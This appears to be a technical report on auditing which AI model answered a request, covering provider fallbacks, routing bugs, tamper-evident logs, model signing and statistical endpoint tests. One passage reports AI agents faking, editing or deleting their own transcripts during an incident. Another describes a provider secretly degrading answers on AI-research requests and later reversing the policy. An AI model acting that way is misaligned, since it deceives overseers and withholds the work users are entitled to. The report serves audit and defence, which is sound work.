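Whether a switch is a problem depends partly on what the provider told its customers. In June 2025 a research manager at OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that the company never silently changes the model behind a name in its API, with one exception, "chatgpt-4o-latest". A customer who chose that name could therefore expect the model to change, although the log would contain the same name before and after the change.

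How Anthropic discloses a fallback depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, automatic switching is on by default in its own apps, which show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. API customers have to turn switching on. Opus 5 is the fallback for biology requests, and Opus 4.8 is the fallback for requests about offensive cybersecurity. The biology category includes toxicology, so a hospital that used Fable 5 might find that another model had drafted its notes on poisoning cases.

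The share of requests that fall back can change without any change to the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new cybersecurity classifier that would also flag more harmless coding requests. In August, Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own services before updating it on other companies' clouds. Two customers who sent the same request on the same day could therefore have received answers from different models.

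Disclosing a policy in general terms may not show which answers it affected. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, an accompanying document stated that the company would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without notifying the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to make these limits visible after widespread criticism. Flagged requests would instead fall back openly to Opus 4.8. The company apologised for hiding the limits and explained that it had done so because users can probe visible limits, which therefore take longer to make robust. A customer who had read the document would have known about the policy, but the log presumably did not show which answers it had affected.

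*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional evaluators couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the full model or a lesser version under the same name. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so an evaluator who ignored the fallbacks would have published Opus 4.8's results as Fable 5's. The evaluator's own software may request the fallback. For example, the testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has an option for naming up to three fallback models.

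### Errors

A provider can also send requests to the wrong servers without knowing it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that, from 5 August 2025, routed some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts. The bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

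Anthropic's account doesn't describe a switch to another named model, so a customer's log would probably have listed Sonnet 4 throughout. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server during this period. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had many poor answers while others had none.

Anthropic took weeks to find the cause, although it controlled the servers. Its quality tests missed the problem, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations. Two other bugs overlapped with this one, which made the complaints look contradictory. One of those bugs occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A customer could have found those characters by searching stored answers, but not by searching model names.

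A model with the right weights can also give worse answers after a change to its prompt or settings. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of its answers. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. If the hospital's doctors complain that their notes have got worse, the auditor should check for changes to prompts and settings before concluding that the provider changed the model.

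### Undisclosed base models and deception

In March 2026 a log of network traffic led to the discovery that Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor had not mentioned this when it launched the model. VentureBeat reported that a developer sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy on his own computer and found a model identifier in an outgoing request. The proxy did much the same job as a gateway that logs the model name sent upstream.

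The identifier was only a label, but both companies confirmed the connection. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation of Composer 2 and that Cursor had access to it through an authorised commercial partnership. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that a Cursor executive told users only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset, mostly code.

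Customers who requested Composer 2 got the model that Cursor sold under that name, so this wasn't model substitution. The missing information was where the weights came from, which would still matter to an organisation that had to approve a model's origin as well as its performance. An auditor who found the identifier would have been wrong to conclude that unmodified Kimi K2.5 was answering, since Cursor had changed the weights.

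Deception is harder to prove, because the auditor must show that the provider knew another model was answering and claimed otherwise. Outside tests, such as an audit of 31 Llama endpoints and a study of unofficial "shadow" services, can produce evidence that an endpoint's answers don't fit its advertised model. That evidence alone doesn't distinguish a dishonest provider from one that loaded the wrong files. Cai and colleagues also warn that a dishonest provider could send only some requests to another model or treat recognisable test questions differently.

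The hospital can clarify the provider's position by asking in writing about particular response IDs, including whether another company handled the requests. An honest provider may discover an error while looking for the answer. If the provider gives a specific answer that later evidence contradicts, the auditor has a much stronger case than matching names in a log could provide.

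## Protecting the log against alteration and omission

Suppose the hospital's log contradicts what the provider wrote about response chatcmpl-52d0. The provider could reply that somebody at the hospital edited the log after the dispute began. An administrator with access to the gateway's database could do that in seconds, and the database might keep no trace. If someone outside the hospital holds a short value computed from the original records, a tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect such an edit, though it doesn't prevent one.

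### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. For each new record, the gateway computes a digest from that record and the previous digest:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}).$$

Here $r_i$ is record number $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. If somebody changes record 4,000, its digest changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who holds the day's last digest can recompute the chain and find that it ends in a different value. The gateway must store each record in a fixed format, because the same fields in a different order would also give a different digest.

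A hash chain is slow to check. To show that record 4,000 belongs to the day's log, the hospital would have to supply a digest for each of the 6,000 later records, about 192 kilobytes. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that the same task in a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain. Their Merkle tree design needed 3 kilobytes.

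A Merkle tree starts with one digest per record. The gateway then computes a digest of each pair of digests and repeats this until one digest, the root, remains. The seven-record example below comes from *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

```
               root
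            /        \
         k              l
       /   \          /   \
      g     h        i     j
     / \   / \      / \    |
    a   b c   d    e   f   |
    |   | |   |    |   |   |
    1   2 3   4    5   6   7
```

An auditor who has record 4 and the root needs only three more digests, c, g and l, to check that the record is in the tree. The auditor computes d from the record, h from c and d, k from g and h, and the root from k and l. If the result equals the root on file, record 4 was in the log. The three digests are called an inclusion proof.

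The hospital's 10,000 records need a tree with 14 levels of pairing, because 10,000 lies between $2^{13}$ (8,192) and $2^{14}$ (16,384). An inclusion proof therefore has 14 digests, or 448 bytes at 32 bytes each, though some records near the end of the day need fewer. The proof contains no text, so the auditor can check the 10:42 record without reading other patients' notes.

The gateway uses a private key to sign the root, the number of records and the time. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, which makes it hard for the hospital to deny later that it issued this root.

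The auditor may also want to check that the log has only grown. After four records, the root of the small tree was k. When the log reaches seven records, the operator supplies l as a consistency proof, and the auditor combines it with k. If the result matches the new root, the first four records are still there, unchanged and in the same order. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ digests for a log of $n$ records. If the hospital issued one root at noon and another at midnight, it could prove that the midnight log extends the noon log with at most 15 digests, or 480 bytes.

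### Why someone outside must hold the root

The hospital can still rewrite its own log. Suppose the safety committee learns that 300 requests went to lab/m-mini because of a spending limit. An administrator could change the model names in those 300 records, recompute the tree and sign the new root with the gateway's key. The altered log would pass every check, because the auditor would have no earlier root to compare it with. Brömme (2026) writes in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that an append-only log within the operator's own trust domain (the systems it controls) "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model".

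The hospital could also keep two versions of the log and give the auditor the root of one and the provider the root of the other. Each version would look correct by itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Certificate Transparency and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach instead require clients to pass every signed root to auditors immediately, so that the auditors can compare them. Their design needs at least one honest auditor and detects nothing if nobody compares the roots.

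The hospital has three main options for lodging its roots.

| Where the root goes | What the parties rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An outside witness, such as an audit firm | The witness keeps every root and doesn't collude with the hospital | Both sides must accept the witness in advance |
| A timestamping service, which signs the root with the current time | The service's clock and signing key | The hospital could get timestamps for two conflicting roots and later produce the one it prefers |
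| A public ledger, or blockchain, which many independent computers maintain | The ledger stays available and nobody can rewrite it | Each entry costs a fee |

Besides storing roots, a witness can require a consistency proof with each new one. It will then detect a rewritten log when the hospital tries to submit the new root.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) argue in *Agent Flight Recorder* that only a public ledger lets parties settle a dispute without having agreed on an intermediary beforehand. They add that a timestamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have already agreed on an auditor. The hospital and its provider can name a witness in their contract. A ledger would be more useful in a dispute with a company the hospital had never dealt with, such as a reseller behind the provider. Even then, that company would have to know which ledger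 account belonged to the hospital, and the hospital would have to hand over the record and its proof.

How often the hospital lodges a root also matters. If it lodges one only at midnight, an administrator has more than 13 hours to change the 10:42 record without detection.

### What it costs

The Agent Flight Recorder is a prototype logging system for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks by calling software tools. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which rules and people approved it, what ran and what changed. It links the records in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and publishes a root for the batch on a public ledger. Each root depends on the previous one, so deleting a whole batch leaves a visible break.

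Bindschaedler and colleagues added these layers one at a time and measured the overhead on synthetic logs of 10,000 events, in batches of 100. They also tampered with the log at ten positions to see which changes each configuration would detect. A fork is a second, conflicting version of the log.

| Version | Median time per event | Time exceeded by 1% of events | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
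|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20 microseconds | 31 microseconds | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48 microseconds | 77 microseconds | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle tree | 49 microseconds | 4 milliseconds | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With public ledger | 48 microseconds | 30 milliseconds | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. The longest delays came when the recorder closed a batch, which it could do in the background. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the full system adds about 48 microseconds per event, but plain logging already took 20, so the increase over plain logging was closer to 28. Either figure is negligible beside the 6.56 seconds the provider took to answer the 10:42 request.

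The ledger fees depend heavily on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation each entry required on a test network, then multiplied it by assumed prices. An entry would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. With 100 records per batch, the hospital would make 100 entries a day, which would cost about $690 on Ethereum or 23 cents on the cheaper network. An average batch would stay open for 14 minutes. The study didn't test a witness or a timestamping service, so it can't show whether the ledger is worth even the lower price.

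Only the root and a link to the previous root go on the ledger. The recorder can encrypt the contents of each record under a separate key, so the hospital could give an auditor the keys to three notes and no others. But if a court obtained the key for a whole batch, it could derive the key for every note in it. The hospital also has to keep the records, since nobody can recover a lost note from its digest.

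Brömme's design is similar, but he proposes it without evaluating its speed, cost or security. His main practical advice is to treat events according to their risk, submitting routine messages in periodic batches and important events, such as changes of access rights, at once. For the hospital, important events would include any edit to the notes-v1 entries and any restart of the inference server. An administrator who did either could not then remove the record from the log unnoticed.

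### What an unchanged record proves

Suppose a witness received a root at noon, and the 10:42 record passes an inclusion check against it. The auditor then knows that the record existed in this form by noon and that nobody has changed it since. The check does not prove that the gateway wrote the record at 10:42, or that anything in it was true.

If an engineer had loaded a test checkpoint on the hospital's own server at 9 a.m., the server's later records would all still contain the name "notes-v1" and have valid inclusion proofs. Linking that name to particular weights requires something else, such as a ledger of checkpoints or a published commitment to the weights.

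Brömme points out that an attacker who controls the logging software could also falsify the record by suppressing a real message and committing a harmless substitute. Schneier and Kelsey's early method for protecting logs on an insecure machine covers only entries written before an attacker takes over the machine.

The attacker may even be the AI system whose actions the log records. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete parts of their own transcripts, and in a few demonstrations had succeeded in faking tool calls. Storing roots outside the agents' reach would have exposed later edits to the committed records, but not a fake call that the software had logged as real.

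### Missing records

A Merkle tree protects only the records that reach it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their recorder's goals, and they note that an auditor can't tell from the log alone whether the recorder left an event out of a batch. The hospital can reduce this problem in three ways.

The gateway can give each request a sequence number on arrival. If the log then contains numbers 6,411 and 6,413 but not 6,412, somebody has to explain the gap, which a crash could have caused. Numbering won't reveal a request that the gateway forwarded without a number, and an administrator could renumber the records before lodging the root.

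The gateway can also give the application a receipt. In Certificate Transparency, a log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, and if the log can't supply one, the timestamp is evidence that the log omitted a certificate it had accepted. The hospital's gateway could likewise return a signed digest of each request and answer, which the notes application would store where the gateway's administrators can't access it. Inclusion proofs for all 10,000 receipts would take about 4.5 megabytes, so the application could check them all each night.

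A direct call to a model produces no receipt, so the hospital still has to compare request counts. If it includes the applications' own counts, the differences can suggest where records went missing.

| Applications sent | Gateway logged | Upstreams received | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,030 | 10,000 | 10,030 | The gateway forwarded 30 requests without keeping records |
| 10,030 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30 requests failed before they reached the gateway |
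| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,030 | Something called an upstream directly, or the gateway retried some requests |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,970 | The gateway answered from its cache or refused some requests |

Equal totals can hide errors that cancel out. If the gateway lost 30 records and wrote 30 others twice, its total would still be 10,000. Matching individual response IDs avoids this problem but takes more work.

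### When the gateway itself is compromised

All of these protections assume that the gateway's software writes accurate records. In March 2026 attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 had malicious code in `proxy_server.py`, a file in its gateway. The code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's but belonged to someone else.

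*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the company's explanation of the attack. LiteLLM's build system ran a security scanner called Trivy without specifying which version to use. A compromised copy of Trivy ran in an environment that contained the passwords for publishing LiteLLM, and the attackers used those passwords to upload their own packages.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. An auditor should use the wider window of 10:39 to 16:00 UTC that day, because LiteLLM advised anyone who installed the package then to check their systems. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which bundles the gateway with its dependencies, were unaffected because the image specified fixed versions of those dependencies.

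Neither account mentions altered logs. But code in that position could have changed records before the gateway computed their digests, and the attackers could have used a stolen database password to edit older ones. A root deposited before the attack would reveal those edits. If the attackers also took the signing key, they could sign false roots, so the hospital should keep that key on a separate machine. It should also log a digest of the gateway's own software at each start, which would let an auditor check later whether a bad version ever ran.

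PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version and digest of every package, and a delay of a few days before installing new releases. Either measure would have kept these two versions out, but using old versions also has risks. After the attack, LiteLLM suggested staying on version 1.82.6 or earlier. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer later disclosed a flaw in how the gateway checked keys in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. That range included 1.82.6 and 1.83.0, the first clean release after the attack.

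Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42208* describes a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway that could let an attacker with no valid key read and possibly modify the gateway's database. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers were using the flaw within days of its publication. A hospital that kept its only log in that database would have had no independent copy from which to restore altered records. Sending each record to a second machine as the gateway writes it would provide that copy.

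A thief with the hospital's provider key could also call the provider directly, bypassing the log. After a compromise, the hospital should replace its provider keys and check its invoices for unlogged calls made since the attack.

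## Tying a model name to one set of weights

A tamper-evident log can show that nobody has changed the name notes-v1 in a record, but the name may have been wrong from the start. For its own servers, the hospital can link the name to particular weights by keeping some additional records. The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute a digest of every weight file and configuration file in M's checkpoint.
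2. Sign the list of digests, after checking the developer's signature if there is one.
3. Enter the list in a register of models, with the safety committee's approval.
4. Check the signature and the digests whenever a server loads the model.
5. Log the digest, the server's identity and the time of loading.
6. Log every change to an alias, a route or an adapter.

An auditor can then trace a request to a server, the server to a digest, and the digest to an approval.

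### The signed list of files

Suppose M's 140 gigabytes of weights come in 30 files, with a few smaller files for the tokeniser, the chat template and the default settings. The hospital needs digests of the small files too, because vLLM takes its default temperature from one of them, and an engineer could change M's answers by editing a single line in that file without changing the weights.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, recommends one signature over the whole list. If each file had its own signature, the hospital could end up with new weights and an old chat template, both validly signed. The list can also have a digest of its own, for example

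$$D = H(p_1 \,\|\, H(f_1) \,\|\, p_2 \,\|\, H(f_2) \,\|\, \dots),$$

where $f_i$ is a file, $p_i$ is its path and the files are in a fixed order. Changing, renaming or adding a file changes $D$. The hospital can put $D$ in its logs and use the full list to find which file is different.

The main format for such lists is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS keeps the list and signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. A publisher can sign with a key it already has, with a certificate, or through Sigstore.

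Sigstore is an open-source project that lets people sign files without keeping a long-term private key. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a work email address. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that identity, and a public log stores the certificate with the signature. This leaves no long-term key to steal, but someone who took over the account could still sign a model. The account's owner can detect this by watching the log for signatures they didn't make, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises.

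### What a signature proves

Anyone can alter a model and sign the result under their own name, so the hospital must specify whose signature it will accept. For Granite 4.2 and earlier models, for instance, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to require the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the organization's working group on AI, gives as a reason that Hugging Face has several publishers of "Llama" models, including Meta, Llama's developer, and security researchers who uploaded malicious models to show that a name isn't enough.

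If the check succeeds, the hospital knows that the expected signer vouched for exactly these files and that nobody changed them between signing and the check. The check would not detect changes made before signing. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by corrupting a checkpoint. If the victims had signed the finished model, the signature would still have been valid. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises developers to sign as early as possible and again at publication.

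A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe, accurate or fair. A developer can add a signed statement that M reached a certain score on a medical test, but the hospital then has to trust the developer's testing. The signature also doesn't show that a server is running the signed files, since it would be equally valid if they were sitting unused on a backup disk.

### Adoption and bills of materials

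Several large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. One of them, a version of Llama 3.1, is 131 gigabytes, nearly as large as M. IBM signed all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints it put on Hugging Face. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, tried automatically signing models at upload with the identity of the uploader's account. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes this as a prototype.

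These tools are not yet stable. IBM calls model signing "an experimental feature" and switched from Sigstore to ordinary certificates with Granite 5.0, so a script that verified the older models would need changing to verify the new ones. The reference software was still labelled "Alpha" in October 2025. In April 2026, PyPI's *recent updates for rh-model-signing* (2026) listed Red Hat's build as a "Tech Preview".

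Automatic checking has made less progress than signing. Google (2025) announced the first full version of the software with plans to build it into machine-learning frameworks, the libraries that load and run models. In July 2026 Maruseac still described checks by PyTorch and JAX, two of the main frameworks, as a future possibility. The hospital should assume that its server will load an unsigned or altered model without warning unless somebody has added a check.

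If M's developer doesn't sign its models, the hospital can sign the list itself after downloading the files. The hospital's signature would show that the files hadn't changed since the committee approved them, but not that they came from the developer.

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a model, such as the base model, the training datasets and the software. It wouldn't show which model a server had loaded, but customers could have learned from a bill of materials for Composer 2 that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5. If a dataset turned out to be faulty, an organisation could also look up every model trained on it.

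SPDX is an international standard for bills of materials for ordinary software, and the Coalition for Secure AI describes SPDX for AI as an emerging standard. Generating bills of materials automatically for models remains a plan. OpenSSF wants developers to sign a statement at each stage of training so that a tool called GUAC can assemble the bill of materials from those statements. OpenSSF listed this among its future plans in July 2025, and a year later Maruseac described it as part of "an ideal future".

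One obstacle is that the signature format allows only one statement per file, so a model with a long history could come with tens of signature files. Version 2 of OMS is meant to combine them, but as of July 2026 the working group had not agreed how. It had considered putting one signed statement on each line of a document, until members noticed that somebody could delete a line without invalidating the other signatures. A seller could use this to remove an unfavourable test result.

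### The register and the history of changes

The register records which checkpoints the hospital has approved and under what conditions. M's entry might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Digest of the file list | 8c1f… |
| Source | Developer's public release, version 2 |
| Signer | The developer, or the hospital if the release was unsigned |
| Approved use | Drafting clinical notes |
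| Approved precision | 16 bits |
| Approved adapters | None |
| Approved by and on | Safety committee, 3 March |
| Withdrawn on | Not withdrawn |

The hospital should mark an old entry as withdrawn rather than delete it, because an auditor needs to know what the committee had approved on a given day. The person who loads models shouldn't be able to edit the register. Otherwise an engineer who wanted to run a test checkpoint could approve it themselves.

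Each time somebody edits the entries behind notes-v1, the gateway should save the complete new configuration under the next version number, with the time, the editor's name and the reason for the change. It should also include the current version number in every request record. With LiteLLM, the saved configuration must include entries from both the database and the configuration file.

### Checking the files when the server loads them

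The check should run as close to loading as possible. The program verifies the signature on the list, recomputes each file's digest, compares the digests with the list and looks up $D$ in the register. If any step fails, the server should refuse to start.

The main cost is reading and hashing 140 gigabytes. At an assumed speed of 2 gigabytes per second, this takes

$$\frac{140 \text{ GB}}{2 \text{ GB/s}} = 70 \text{ seconds}.$$

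Verifying M would take 4 minutes and 40 seconds on a slow disk that delivers half a gigabyte per second. A 2024 copy of Sigstore's *Model Transparency* gives a time of 1.8 seconds for verifying a 14-gigabyte model, and at that rate M would take 18 seconds. Because OMS stores a digest for each file, a program can hash several files in parallel. The server has to read the files anyway, so hashing the data as it loads into memory might add very little time.

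Checking the weights takes a minute or so, which is acceptable for a server that restarts once a day but too slow to do before every answer, since an answer takes about six seconds. The hospital therefore has to check the weights when the server loads them and rely on other records for the time between loading and a request.

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes a procedure in which a customer can easily check the wrong copy of a model. NVIDIA's packaged inference server, NIM, automatically compares the files it downloads with stored checksums, but it doesn't verify the signature. To do that, the customer finds the model profile the server selected in the start-up log, looks up the matching version in the catalogue, downloads it and its signature, and checks the new copy. A success message means NVIDIA signed the files in the new download. It applies to the running server only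 if the customer looked up the right version and the server's files are identical to the downloaded ones.

### Tracing one request

At 14:03 a doctor requested a draft note, and server 4, one of the hospital's own, answered. The auditor needs four records:

| Record | Contents | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's request record | 14:03:22 to 14:03:29; notes-v1; route version 12; server 4 | From the request to the server |
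| Change history | Version 12, from 11:15: notes-v1 goes to servers 1 to 4, then to overflow-1 | From the name to the allowed destinations |
| Server's load record | Server 4; ready at 13:50:08; digest 8c1f…; 16 bits; no adapters | From the server to the digest |
| Register | 8c1f… is M; approved for 16 bits with no adapters | From the digest to the approval |

The auditor finds server 4's last load before 14:03:22, which was at 13:50, and confirms that the server didn't restart or load anything else before 14:03:29. If the next load was at 18:20, the 13:50 record covers this request and every other request to server 4 between those two loads. If the digest recorded at 13:50 had not been in the register, the same search would have listed all the notes that an unapproved model drafted that afternoon.

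A missing load record could lead the auditor to the wrong digest. Suppose an engineer loaded a test checkpoint at 13:58 and the server failed to log it. The auditor would find the 13:50 record and conclude that M had answered. If the server numbered each load before trying to log it, a gap in the numbers would reveal the missing record. The operating system also records when a program started, so the auditor can look for restarts that have no load record.

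If the gateway's clock and the server's clock can differ by two seconds, it is unclear which weights answered a request logged within two seconds of a load. The 14:03 request came 13 minutes after the load, so a small clock error wouldn't change which weights it is matched to.

The auditor can run this search on all 10,000 requests. If the records are complete, the search will find a digest for each of the 8,000 requests that went to the hospital's own servers. For the other 2,000, it will get only as far as the provider's address.

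### A proposal for two ledgers

The hospital still has to protect the load records and the register from later changes. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) sketch a way to do this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Their paper addresses a different danger, in which an attacker takes over an inference server and hides the model's weights in ordinary answers to smuggle them out. To detect this, a separate trusted server checks a random sample of logged answers. The method fails if the attacker can change the log, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest two ledgers in an appendix.

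The "inference ledger" and the "model ledger" are Merkle trees. The first has one leaf for each inference record, and the second has one for each checkpoint. Whenever the inference server loads a request, an answer or a model into memory, it computes the item's hash and checks that the relevant ledger contains it. A trusted logging device can sign the hashes with a private key that no other machine has.

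Other systems that refer to the ledgers keep copies of the hashes they have seen and periodically check that the ledgers still contain them. An attacker who wanted to remove M from the model ledger would also have to alter the copies on all those systems. At the hospital, the gateway, the register and the inference servers could each keep copies.

Rinberg and colleagues offer this as "one idea" and did not build or test it. The check is weak in their own setting because the attacker may control the inference server that performs it. Such an attacker could skip the check or report M's hash after loading something else. The check is more reliable for catching mistakes, such as an engineer loading the wrong directory, or when an independent machine repeats it.

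Membership in both ledgers also wouldn't show which model produced which answer. Even if the 14:03 record were in one tree and M in the other, another approved model could have written the note. The hospital could fix this by adding the load record's digest to each inference record before hashing that record.

### Where the trace breaks

**Weights swapped after the check.** If the program hashes the files and the server then reads them again, someone could replace a file in between. Hashing the same data that is loaded into memory closes this gap, and read-only storage makes a swap harder. Some inference servers can also accept new weights while running, so the hospital should disable that feature or log each use of it. An administrator with full control of server 4 could still make it log M's digest while it ran another model. Hardware attestation can provide evidence that the check ran.

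**A quantised copy.** The server will refuse to load a saved 4-bit copy of M that isn't in the register, but the mismatch doesn't show whether the files are a rounded version of M or an unrelated model. The Coalition for Secure AI says that whoever makes a derived model should give it a new signature. The hospital's register should also list the original's digest and the tool and settings used to make the copy. If the tool gives identical results each time, an auditor can repeat the conversion and compare digests. Rounding the weights during loading doesn't change the files' digests, so the load record needs a separate field for precision.

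vLLM can keep the base model M and several adapters in memory and choose among them by the model name in each request. If the load record at 13:50 lists M and an adapter for cardiology notes, the auditor can't tell whether M alone or M with the adapter wrote the 14:03 note. The gateway therefore has to log the exact model name it sent to server 4. Each adapter also needs its own digest in the register, because an engineer could put a new file under an existing adapter's name. If the server can add adapters while running, it must log the time of each addition and removal.

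**A provider that discloses no digest.** For the 10:42 request, the trace ends at api.provider.example. The hospital can require the provider by contract to keep load records and to supply the digest for any response ID. A signed digest would be better than a returned model name because the provider couldn't later deny having named those particular files. But the provider could still sign M's digest and run something else. If the provider supplies nothing, the hospital can only examine the responses for signs of another model.

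## Testing an endpoint from the outside

The hospital can test the provider's endpoint by sending it prompts and comparing the answers with ones it knows came from M. The hospital can do this more easily than most customers because M's weights are public and it has already checked the copies on its own servers. A customer of a closed model has to use the developer's endpoint as the reference and trust that that endpoint runs the right model.

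### False alarms and power

M writes a different note each time, so an auditor can't simply check whether two answers match. The test has to compare distributions. If $P(y|x)$ is the probability that M gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y|x)$ is the same probability at the endpoint, the two hypotheses are

$$H_0: Q(y|x) = P(y|x) \text{ for every test prompt}, \qquad H_1: Q(y|x) \neq P(y|x) \text{ for at least one}.$$

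Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this formulation in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* and point out its main limit. A hidden system prompt, a search tool or a change of settings also makes $Q$ differ from $P$. If the auditor rejects $H_0$, the endpoint behaves differently from the reference, but the cause is still unknown.

Most of these tests produce a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the endpoint is honest. The auditor flags the endpoint when the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, usually 5%. That level is the false-alarm rate, the share of honest endpoints that the test flags. An auditor who tested 24 honest endpoints at 5% would expect to flag about one.

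A test's power is the share of substituting endpoints that it flags. Power depends on the substitute model, the number of requests and the fraction of traffic the provider diverts, so a power figure means little without all three. It also means little without the false-alarm rate, since a test that flagged every endpoint would have a power of 100%.

### Names and writing styles

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but the reply is generated text and can be wrong. The provider can add a system prompt telling any model to call itself M, and models can pick up other models' names from their training data. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that such questions can't distinguish between sizes, versions or quantised copies of a model. A 4-bit copy of M would presumably give the same name as the original.

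A text classifier identifies a model by its style instead. The auditor collects answers from several known models and trains a program to tell them apart. According to *One Token Is Enough*, one such classifier correctly identified which of five models wrote a chat response 97% of the time, but it needed long answers. A classifier might therefore catch a provider that answered with another company's model. A quantised copy of M would probably be harder to detect, because its style should be close to the original's.

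LLMmap, a fingerprint test, needs far fewer answers because its designers chose prompts that different models answer in distinctive ways. It turns the answers into a point and finds the nearest point in a database of known models. *One Token Is Enough* credits it with identifying 42 model versions from eight prompts. Because some point is always nearest, LLMmap will name a known model even when the provider runs one that isn't in the database, so the auditor also has to check how far away that point is.

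### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, avoid the need for a database. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from M and from the endpoint, then measures how far apart the two sets are. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For one prompt, it is

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(z,z')] - 2E[k(y,z)],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from M, $z$ and $z'$ are two answers from the endpoint, and $k$ measures how similar two answers are. The auditor averages the result over all the prompts. Gao and colleagues got their best results with a very simple $k$, the number of positions at which both answers have the same token.

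Suppose two of M's answers agree on average at 12 of their 50 positions, and so do two of the endpoint's. If an answer from M and one from the endpoint also agree on average at 12 positions, the discrepancy is $12 + 12 - 24 = 0$. If they agree at only 9, it is $12 + 12 - 18 = 6$. To judge whether 6 is large, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recompute the discrepancy, perhaps a thousand times. If ten of the thousand splits give 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

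In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia and took an average of ten answers per snippet from each of the two models being compared. The test's median power was 77.4% across a range of changes, but power varied widely. In a harder version that compared characters rather than tokens, with Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, power was 100% against a 4-bit copy, 76% against the previous release, Llama 3 8B, and 7% against an 8-bit copy. The false-alarm rate was 5%, so the test flagged the 8-bit copy only slightly more often than it would flag an unchanged model.

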